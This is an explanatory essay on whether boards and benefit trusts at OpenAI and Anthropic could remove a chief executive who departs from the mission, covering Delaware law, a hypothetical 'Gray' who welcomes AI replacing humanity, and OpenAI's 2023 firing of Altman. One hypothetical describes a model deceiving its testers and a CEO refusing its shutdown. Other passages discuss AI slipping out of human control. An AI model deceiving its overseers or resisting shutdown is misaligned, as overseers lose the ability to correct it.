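# Boards and benefit trusts as checks on AI chief executives

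## How a board or trust holds power over a chief executive

A chief executive runs a company from day to day, and the board of directors can replace the chief executive. At most companies the directors answer to stockholders, who want a return on their money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also each have a mission, a public purpose set out in their founding documents. At each company, a body that exists to serve the mission has a say over who sits on the board. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. At Anthropic the body is a trust, and the mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

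A mission-bound director is one whose legal duty runs wholly or partly to the company's mission, and not only to stockholders. On paper, such directors have the power to act when a chief executive diverges, meaning that the executive's aims differ from the mission. Whether they could really remove a diverging chief executive depends first on ordinary company law.

### Dismissing an officer and removing a director

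Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. The board or the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause.

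Stockholders therefore have power over the people who have power over the chief executive, but not over the chief executive directly. Philippe Buhannic, who founded the venture-backed company TradingScreen, lost on this point in court. By the time of the dispute, Pierre Schroeder was TradingScreen's chief executive and chaired its board. Buhannic and a family member, relying on a majority of the common stock, signed a document that purported to dismiss Schroeder as chief executive, remove him from the board and replace an independent director, Piero Grandi.

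Stark and Giovannelli (2018) explain in *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* why all three moves failed. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that only the board could hire and fire officers, so Schroeder remained chief executive. He also kept his board seat. Stockholders can remove directors, but TradingScreen's stockholders had agreed among themselves to keep the serving chief executive in one of the common stock's seats, so they could not remove Schroeder as a director while the board kept him as chief executive. Grandi stayed on the board because nobody had given him notice of the charges or a chance to contest them, which Delaware law requires when stockholders remove a director for cause.

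Founders can give stockholders a direct say over officers by writing it into the certificate of incorporation, the company's charter. It is less clear that a bylaw can do this. In a 2015 case, which Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* summarises, the same court struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers. The judge in Buhannic's case suggested that a bylaw limiting the board's power over officers might be valid, but that a private agreement among stockholders would not be.

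The separation also protects a chief executive who sits on the board, as many do. Only stockholders can remove a director, a rule that Mondaq traces through a 2010 Delaware ruling. A chief executive whom the board dismisses may therefore keep the seat and vote at the next board meeting.

### Duties, trusts and special shares

A Lumen Learning textbook defines a fiduciary as a person who holds power for someone else's benefit. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of care and loyalty that comes with that power. For example, a director may not vote to sell the company's land to her brother at half its value. In an ordinary Delaware company, the duty ultimately serves stockholder value, but the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic change whom or what it serves.

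The simplest change is to put a nonprofit board in charge. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors have a duty to its purpose, so the board of a charitable hospital can close a profitable wing if patients would do better without it. A nonprofit can also control a business. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, though the campaign group Not For Private Gain interprets the Foundation's right to remove them as one that others may also hold.

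OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter (Delaware Code, *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*). Delaware introduced the form in 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on PBC directors' duties until July 29, 2026. In that case, described in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), stockholders sued over a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook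 held that PBC directors cannot have that as their only aim, and he dismissed the claims. He relied on a statutory safe harbour, under which a PBC director meets her duty if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

That standard is very forgiving. The case concerned a financing, so applying it to a dismissal is an inference, but directors who looked into a chief executive who was making the company money would probably be equally safe from stockholder claims whether they dismissed him on mission grounds or kept him. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

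A purpose trust can supply some of the missing pressure. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees cheat them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary, and a person appointed under its terms, or by the court if the terms appoint no one, may enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an example. Its purpose mirrors the company's own, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the trust.

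A special class of stock can give trustees power over a company, because voting rights need not be proportional to money invested. A Delaware charter can reserve the election of certain directors to the holders of one class of shares, and only those holders can then remove those directors without cause. At Anthropic, a single Class T share held by the trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold another single share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, leaving 49.9% for all the holders of ordinary Class A shares together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

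Anthropic says it created the trust because of externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company, and Anthropic argued when it announced the trust that AI might create externalities of unprecedented size before laws and norms caught up. PBC status allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh the public's interests but made them accountable only to stockholders, so the company added the trust. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry. TIME reported that Altman helped design a structure whose directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits, so that the company could build powerful AI away from market incentives.

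These explanations are the companies' own and mostly concern pressure from investors and competitors. A chief executive whose personal aims are harmful poses a different threat, possibly in more than one way.

### Self-interest, appetite for risk and different ends

Self-interest is the most familiar reason a chief executive's aims diverge from the company's. For example, a chief executive might steer a ten-year data-centre lease to a firm in which she secretly owns a third of the shares. Under Delaware's rules on interested officers, the lease would be safe from challenge on account of her stake if she had disclosed the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors had approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested stockholders or proof that the terms were fair would also protect it. Because she disclosed nothing and sought no approval, once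 a director discovers her stake there is little left to dispute except whether the price was fair.

An executive willing to take more risk than the mission can bear is harder to deal with, because he may want exactly what his directors want. Suppose he believes the worst outcome for humanity is a careless rival reaching advanced AI first, so he cuts the testing of a new model from eight weeks to two. Israel told TIME that being in the market early with the best model has a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. The executive puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, while his directors put it at one in fifty. Neither side can prove its estimate before the launch, but at least the decision they disagree about is visible to everyone.

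Some executives have different ultimate ends and would accept or even welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. A few prominent people in the industry reportedly think this way. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, which recounts a conversation from the book *Life 3.0*. In it Larry Page, then chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Landymore's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* notes that Price calls people in this camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". Elon Musk described Page similarly under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.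 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Page had accused him of putting humanity's survival above AI's.

Other people's recollections are weak evidence of what Page believes, and Musk was a litigant explaining why OpenAI existed. The position is clear enough, though, and according to Price, few people hold it, but some of them are influential.

Suppose Gray runs a company whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, but sincerely believes it would be a good outcome if AI systems eventually displaced people altogether. He takes no side payments, keeps to the testing schedule and files accurate reports. The rules on interested officers do not apply to him, because he has no financial interest to disclose. TradingScreen's bylaws let its directors remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's contract rights. Under similar bylaws, Gray's board could dismiss him even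 if he had broken no rule.

### Five steps on a seven-seat board

For the check on Gray to work, his directors must learn the facts, judge them against the mission, assemble a majority, dismiss him and make the dismissal last. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a four-in-five chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones. They would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the check would usually fail even though each step was likely to succeed.

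Suppose the board has seven seats. A purpose trust elects four directors, and stockholders elect the other three: two investors' representatives and Gray. Each director has one vote, so the trust's four can outvote the other three if they vote together.

The four directors may never learn that there is anything to vote on, in which case nobody proposes a motion and Gray stays in charge. Gray has told friends over dinner that he hopes machines will succeed us. At board meetings, the directors see accurate reports from his staff on revenue, safety results and hiring plans. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so the four run little legal risk by looking no further.

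Suppose instead that a departing employee sends the directors a recording of the dinner. One of the trust's four directors thinks that a man who welcomes humanity's replacement cannot lead a company that exists for humanity's benefit. Another objects that Gray has not done anything. A third argues that "humanity" might reasonably include its digital descendants. The directors have the facts but cannot agree on what they mean, so they move on without making a decision.

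Even if all four of the trust's directors conclude that Gray has departed from the mission, they must all vote to remove him when the full board of seven attends. Delaware's default rule then requires four votes and lets Gray vote on his own dismissal. Gray and the investors' representatives vote against, so if one of the trust's directors abstains, the motion fails with three votes out of seven. If their opponents stayed away, three votes would be enough, because the four directors would make a quorum. The four can't avoid a meeting by acting in writing, because that requires the consent of every director, including Gray. The trustees could replace the director who abstained, but they would first have to learn what had happened, judge it and agree on a response while Gray stayed in office. If the directors serve staggered terms, the trustees would also need cause to remove one, unless the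 charter provides otherwise.

A majority can still fail to carry out the dismissal. The four may have no successor ready and wait for a better moment that never comes. Or the trustees may lose patience and send Gray a dismissal letter themselves. Unless the charter gives them power over officers, the letter has no effect, just as Buhannic's document had none at TradingScreen.

Finally, suppose the board meets, votes four to three and dismisses Gray properly. He keeps his seat on the board, and the four cannot remove him from it. Investors threaten to withhold money and senior engineers threaten to leave. If one of the four then changes her mind, she, Gray and the investors' representatives form a majority of four and can reappoint him. If she resigns instead, the remaining six could split three to three, unable to reappoint Gray or agree on a successor until the trust fills her seat. OpenAI's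 board faced similar pressure after it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, he was chief executive again.

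## What counts as departing from the mission

Gray's directors heard a recording of him welcoming humanity's replacement and still could not agree whether he had departed from the mission. Real directors could easily have the same trouble, because the missions at OpenAI and Anthropic are each one sentence long and neither defines "humanity".

### The two wordings

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its Charter, which sets out the principles for carrying out the mission, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI in a "responsible" way, so that humanity benefits over the long term.

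OpenAI's mission statement describes a result, and under its Charter OpenAI will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that result. Anthropic's describes a way of working and the purpose of the work, so an Anthropic executive could fall short by building carelessly even if no harm followed. Because OpenAI's statement refers to "all of" humanity, its directors must also consider who benefits. If AGI made a fifth of the world rich and everyone else poorer, that would plainly fail OpenAI's wording, while Anthropic's directors could argue about whether humanity as a whole had gained.

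Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its 318-page prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but it warns investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose. A bad result is therefore weak evidence that an executive has departed from the mission. Directors have to look at what the executive was trying to do and how they went about it.

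OpenAI has also reworded its mission. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). The filing for 2024 omitted "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine filings. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

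In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It kept the mission sentence but left out the Charter's declaration that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed. The mission itself did not change, but it is so short that directors would probably use the principles to interpret it. If they do, they will be judging the chief executive partly by a standard he wrote.

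### How much room the law leaves

A nonprofit's directors can choose how to pursue its purpose, but not the purpose itself. The directors of a cancer charity may fund surgery or screening, but they may not switch to funding opera because they prefer it. They also have no stockholders' returns to weigh. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes a legally enforceable duty to favour the public's interests over investors'. But almost any plausible means will qualify when the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity, so the duty rules out little except serving interests other than humanity's.

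Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance three considerations but doesn't assign them weights. If delaying a launch by three months would cost stockholders $2 billion and lower the chance of serious harm by an amount nobody can measure, the directors could lawfully choose either to delay or to launch.

Courts will rarely second-guess directors. Even an informed and disinterested decision falls outside the safe harbour if no person of sound judgment would approve it. But Simmerman and colleagues explain that, in the July 2026 ruling, the court took this condition to exclude only corporate waste, which is roughly a bargain so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would strike it. Under the Delaware Code, directors who have no conflict of interest but get the balance wrong have not, for that reason, acted disloyally or in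 bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. This protects directors' own money, because a Delaware company can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Not For Private Gain's *Follow up* objected that directors of a public benefit corporation would not by default have to put OpenAI's mission first. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) now requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but on other matters they balance it against other interests.

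This deference applies only to directors. Section 365 requires the board to "manage or direct" the company in a balanced way, and the chief executive runs it under that direction. The safe harbour covers "a director" and does not mention officers. A chief executive who sits on the board is therefore protected when he votes as a director, but the text does not protect what he does as chief executive. Delaware case law on the duties of PBC officers remains scarce, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, so this reading rests on the statute's wording. If it is right, a court would defer to the balance the board strikes, but the board need not defer to the chief executive's. The directors can replace him if they think his balance is mistaken, even if it is lawful.

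Directors do not usually have to prove that a chief executive did anything wrong before dismissing him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said it had lost confidence in him. A board needs no better legal reason than that. The difficulty comes afterwards, when staff who might leave and investors who might withhold money ask why. The directors can say that he departed from the mission, but this is a good answer only if they can identify which part he departed from.

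A PBC's directors can prepare for that conversation by setting specific standards in advance. At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and the facts about how the company did. If a board had adopted the standard that no model goes on sale before outside testers finish, it would have a much firmer basis for judging a departure from the mission than one sentence about humanity.

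### Four executives

Suppose a chief executive drops outside testing of a new model to launch before a rival and bring in more revenue. The word "responsible" in Anthropic's mission statement covers this directly. OpenAI's mission statement has no such word, but OpenAI commits in its Charter to minimising conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

She will probably say that revenue serves the mission rather than admit that she traded safety for money, and at OpenAI she could cite the chair of the board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's stake becomes more valuable as OpenAI succeeds as a company, and that the nonprofit will spend this wealth on philanthropy such as curing diseases. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' returns when deciding a safety issue. But money for curing diseases is arguably a benefit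 to humanity, so she could present the same early launch as a decision made purely for the mission. Her directors would have to answer that the extra money does not make up for the extra risk. This is still the easiest of the four cases, because they can point to a test that did not happen.

Even a chief executive who seems to serve the mission best, by giving up a commercial lead for safety, could lose her job. She would have strong support in OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and help a rival that is close to building AGI first, provided the rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But her critics could quote the same Charter, where OpenAI also says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the promise, though he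 expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on safety problems before going further.

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed from the start that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. A chief executive who slowed development while competitors did not would break with that strategy, but hardly with the mission, since a company can serve humanity's long-term benefit without leading the industry. Her directors might fairly dismiss her because they expect a careless competitor to take the lead. They should then say that they disagree with her about how to serve the mission, not that she has abandoned it.

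In the third case, engineers discover that a model has been deceiving its testers and ask to shut it down. The chief executive refuses because she believes the model is conscious and that shutting it down would be killing it. OpenAI's public commitments weigh against her refusal, because its *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control".

At Anthropic she could appeal to the balancing duty, which covers the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". The statute does not expressly limit "those" to humans, and it defines a public benefit as a positive effect on "persons, entities, communities or interests". Delaware's courts have barely begun to interpret the duty, so it is unclear whether a model could count. Even if it could, the directors would weigh its interests alongside several others and would owe no duty to the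 model itself.

Whether the chief executive has departed from the mission depends largely on what she is refusing. Engineers can stop running a model and keep a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produced. If she agrees to that, the danger ends without anyone destroying the model, and little of her conflict with the mission remains. If she insists that the model keep running while it deceives its testers, she is putting it ahead of the people it might harm, and her directors can dismiss her without settling whether it is conscious.

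Gray, who praises AI successors and follows every safety rule, is much harder to judge. He meets the first half of Anthropic's wording, because he develops AI responsibly. The second half, which states the purpose of the work, is harder for him to meet. At OpenAI he would be working competently towards a result that he may not want. Gray can reply that he does want AI to benefit humanity, and that humanity includes its digital descendants.

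### Whether "humanity" includes digital descendants

The case for excluding them has four steps:

1. Directors should give a word in a founding document its ordinary meaning unless the document defines it otherwise.
2. "Humanity" ordinarily means human beings.
3. A future in which AI has displaced all human beings does not benefit human beings.
4. An executive who aims at that future is therefore aiming at something the mission rules out.

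OpenAI's Charter supports the second step, since it defines AGI by comparison with humans and AGI is what is supposed to benefit humanity. The third step is weaker than it looks. Every past generation has died and left the world to its successors, and we don't usually conclude that history failed to benefit humanity. If people freely chose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines they admired, it would be hard to say which of them had been made worse off.

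Gray would argue differently:

1. Humanity matters because people can think, love and suffer, and not because of their biology.
2. Future AI systems could have the same capacities.
3. People will have made those systems and trained them on human culture, so the systems will be our descendants in much the way that children are.
4. A mission to benefit humanity, especially over the long term, therefore covers them.

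Nobody knows whether the second step is true, and the answer matters a great deal even to people who start out sympathetic to one side. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the author says he once saw an unbridgeable gap in values between Page's camp and Musk's, but he can imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic story, future AIs are a lot like humans, only smarter.

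The argument's weakness is its last step. Dogs can suffer, and they matter, but they are not part of humanity, and a company may choose to serve only some of those who matter. Delaware's definition of a public benefit is probably broad enough to let a company name digital minds as beneficiaries, but OpenAI and Anthropic named humanity.

Some people who favour AI successors could not use Gray's argument. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* quotes Daniel Faggella, who wants AI developers to create a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so valuable that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". A website promoting effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, goes further and declares "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". An executive with either view could not honestly claim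 that his successors were still humanity.

Gray's reading also gives him less support than he needs, because it adds digital beings to those who should benefit without removing anyone. OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", so people alive today must still benefit. Machines that pushed them aside against their will would violate the mission on either reading, though a slow handover that everyone accepted might satisfy it on Gray's. The directors would learn more by asking Gray what should happen to people who refuse a handover than by arguing with him about the meaning of "humanity".

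### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Few directors will have a recording of a conversation. They are more likely to have somebody's account of it, and the best-known such account is Elon Musk's. He testified about the exchange that led Larry Page to call him a "speciesist." Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied this would be fine so long as AI survived.

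Musk's account is one-sided. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lead counsel attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle and now ran a rival for-profit laboratory. Page had not commented on the testimony, according to TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*.

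Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Fortune (2023), following Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places an argument about AI replacing humans at Musk's birthday party in 2013. International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, citing the New York Times, places the insult at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015. The two men may have argued more than once.

The differences over what Page believed matter more. Musk testified that Page would accept human extinction. In *Life 3.0*, Page expects things to turn out well if people leave digital minds free. In another account, he predicts that humans will eventually merge with intelligent machines. Somebody who expects a merger might satisfy even the strict reading of "humanity", while somebody who accepts extinction would satisfy neither reading. If Page had worked for a company with a mission like OpenAI's,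 his directors could not have judged him without knowing which of these views he held.

### Beliefs or conduct

If the directors do know what Gray believes, there is a good case for acting on it. A chief executive makes many choices that no safety rule covers, such as whom to promote and which research to fund, and his aims guide him in those choices. If he would welcome the loss of human control, his first serious breach might leave nobody able to correct him. Boards also consider a candidate's aims when they hire a chief executive, and it would be strange if they had to ignore those aims once he started.

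On the other hand, people hold plenty of opinions that never affect their work. A pacifist, for example, can audit an arms manufacturer honestly. If executives learn that they can be fired for what they say at dinner, they will stop sharing their opinions with anyone who might repeat them, and directors will know less. Conduct also leaves records that other people can check, which makes it harder for directors who merely dislike a chief executive to invent an offence. Staff are also more likely to accept a dismissal over a cancelled test than one over a philosophical view.

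Let *p* be the chance that Gray acts on his belief with disastrous results, *q* the chance that his successor brings about a disaster, *L* the loss in either case, and *C* the harm from the upheaval of dismissing him. As a rough test, the directors should ask whether (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *C*. If they left out *q* and *L* were the end of humanity, they would have to dismiss almost any chief executive, because nobody's *p* is zero.

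Suppose the loss, *L*, is 100 times the harm from the upheaval, *C*, and the successor's risk is 1%. If the directors put Gray's risk at 3%, replacing him avoids an expected loss of 2*C*, which is more than the harm from the upheaval, so they should replace him. If the recording raises their estimate only to 1.5%, replacing him avoids an expected loss of only half of *C*, so they should keep him. With a large enough *L*, the smaller difference would also justify replacing him, but the directors would then have to distinguish a 1.5% risk from a 1% risk based on one dinner.

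It seems reasonable, then, for directors to act on a belief when it bears on a decision the job will involve. Gray's belief bears on whether he would stop a model that was slipping out of human control. The directors could ask him to hand that decision to somebody else. If he agrees and keeps his word, they have much less reason to dismiss him for what he thinks. If he refuses, they can act on the refusal, which is conduct and not only a belief.

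### The directors' own values

Gray could object that directors who dismiss him over his ends are only enforcing their own. His reading of "humanity" is contestable, but so is a director's opinion that a 1% risk is too high, and the public elected neither of them. Soon after Altman's dismissal, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* pointed out that some of the directors who ousted him had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. At least two of Anthropic's trustees at the time had such ties too. In an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as a set of "echo chambers" whose members really think they are working for humanity's good. She said that someone immersed in them might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

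Somebody's values will determine what counts as departing from the mission. If the directors don't decide, the chief executive will, and he is one person with a large stake in the outcome. Directors at least need a majority and must answer to a written text. Even if Anthropic's Class T stock passed to someone with no obligation to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees have no financial stake, serve one-year terms and must consider the views of the chief executive and the directors before appointing a new trustee.

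These safeguards protect better against self-interest than against a shared outlook. The trustees choose their own successors, so a shared outlook could last for decades, and a one-sentence purpose restrains them only loosely. Critics of effective altruism fear one such outlook, but trustees could share a different one. thezvi thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees of that kind might listen to Gray's recording, check that his reports were accurate and see nothing to worry about.

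More exact wording would help. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to state in its public PBC charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. A clause defining "humanity" as human beings would settle much of Gray's case before he took the job, and its drafters would have had no particular executive in mind. But the clause would also bind later directors who might know far more about whether digital minds can suffer.

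## How directors find out what an executive is doing and wants

Gray's directors learned what he thought only because a departing employee sent them a recording. Most boards have to rely on reports, conversations with staff and outside checks, and a chief executive has some influence over all of them. During 2023, OpenAI's directors came to distrust what Sam Altman told them, and they built their case against him largely from screenshots.

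### What reaches a part-time board

The board that dismissed Altman had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) describes the board as unpaid. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an excerpt from his sworn testimony of October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

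The outside directors also had little help checking what the company's managers told them, because nobody worked full time for the nonprofit. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court why the nonprofit had no full-time employees until just before the lawsuit. Altman answered that its wealth was mostly equity that it could not readily turn into cash.

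A chief executive can filter reports to the board without lying. Suppose he cuts the testing of a new model from eight weeks to two. His report can truthfully state that the model passed every test, but omit how many tests his staff dropped. He can put the new schedule on page 90 of papers that arrive the night before the meeting, or mention the launch only after it has happened. Few part-time directors would read as far as page 90, and the law does little to make them.

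Staff know much more than the reports contain, but the chief executive influences their pay and promotion. Much of what the public knows about this at OpenAI comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of people for a book. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi, who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, summarises her account. In that account, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. A person familiar with the directors' thinking told Bloomberg News that employees approached the directors warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Altman was open to different points of view and that his senior team had unanimously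 asked for his return.

Auditors are more independent, but they look mainly at money, so an audit will not reveal whether two weeks of safety testing was enough. An auditor might discover that a chief executive secretly profits from a data-centre lease, if somebody recognises the owners of the firm that receives the rent. Auditors ask managers to list their ties to firms the company does business with, but a dishonest executive would leave that one out.

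Outside evaluators can examine safety directly, but the company usually decides which version of a model they test, how long they have and who reads their findings. An executive who wants a favorable report can give them a narrow task and a short deadline without making anything in the report false.

Some companies have written rules about what must reach the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the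 risks other companies' AI creates anyway. If the chief executive judges how heavily the case relies on that argument, he has some control over when the directors get a vote. Sharma suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

### What OpenAI's directors learned before the vote

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 interview that nobody had told the board beforehand and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints the transcript. She presumably meant the outside directors, since several others worked at the company. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, but a board that learns about its company's most important product from social media has no chance to ask before the launch whether the product is ready.

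Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In Hagey's account, as Zvi reports it, Altman said his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons, so the two sides seem to agree that he owned it. His explanation may well be true, but it does not explain why he had not told the directors.

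The most serious claims concern safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey, Altman told the directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Toner checked and found it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors about it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the 2026 trial, lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to act.

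The approvals are unusually good evidence because a director could compare what Altman had said with what the safety board had done. In October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, Altman tried to have her removed and told some directors that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed sources. McCauley disputed this. The directors could also check such a claim themselves, by talking to each other rather than relying on a manager's report.

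OpenAI's spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. But the same article reported that, during the talks about his return, he had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. That offer is difficult to explain if he thought he had misrepresented nobody, but it is not a confession, because people offer apologies in negotiations for many reasons.

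By then the directors were also hearing from executives. In *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, lennxa quotes Hagey's account of a late-September phone call in which Sutskever hesitated for some time before telling Toner, "You should talk to Mira more." Toner said that two executives then told the board they could not trust Altman, described a toxic atmosphere and sent supporting documents.

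Sutskever collected his evidence in a 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he prepared it because the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for screenshots. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He testified that he thought the directors should fire Altman. He also sent them a similar memo about Brockman.

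Murati later testified about one of the memo's episodes, saying Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her wider complaint that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

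Altman rejected all this at the trial. Musk's lawyer said Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it, and he blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Daily Journal adds that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", admitted to lying occasionally and doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him.

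### What was documented and what was alleged

The claims against Altman vary a good deal in how well anyone can check them:

| Matter | Basis | Altman's or OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the startup fund | Apparently undisputed | Temporary, for tax reasons |
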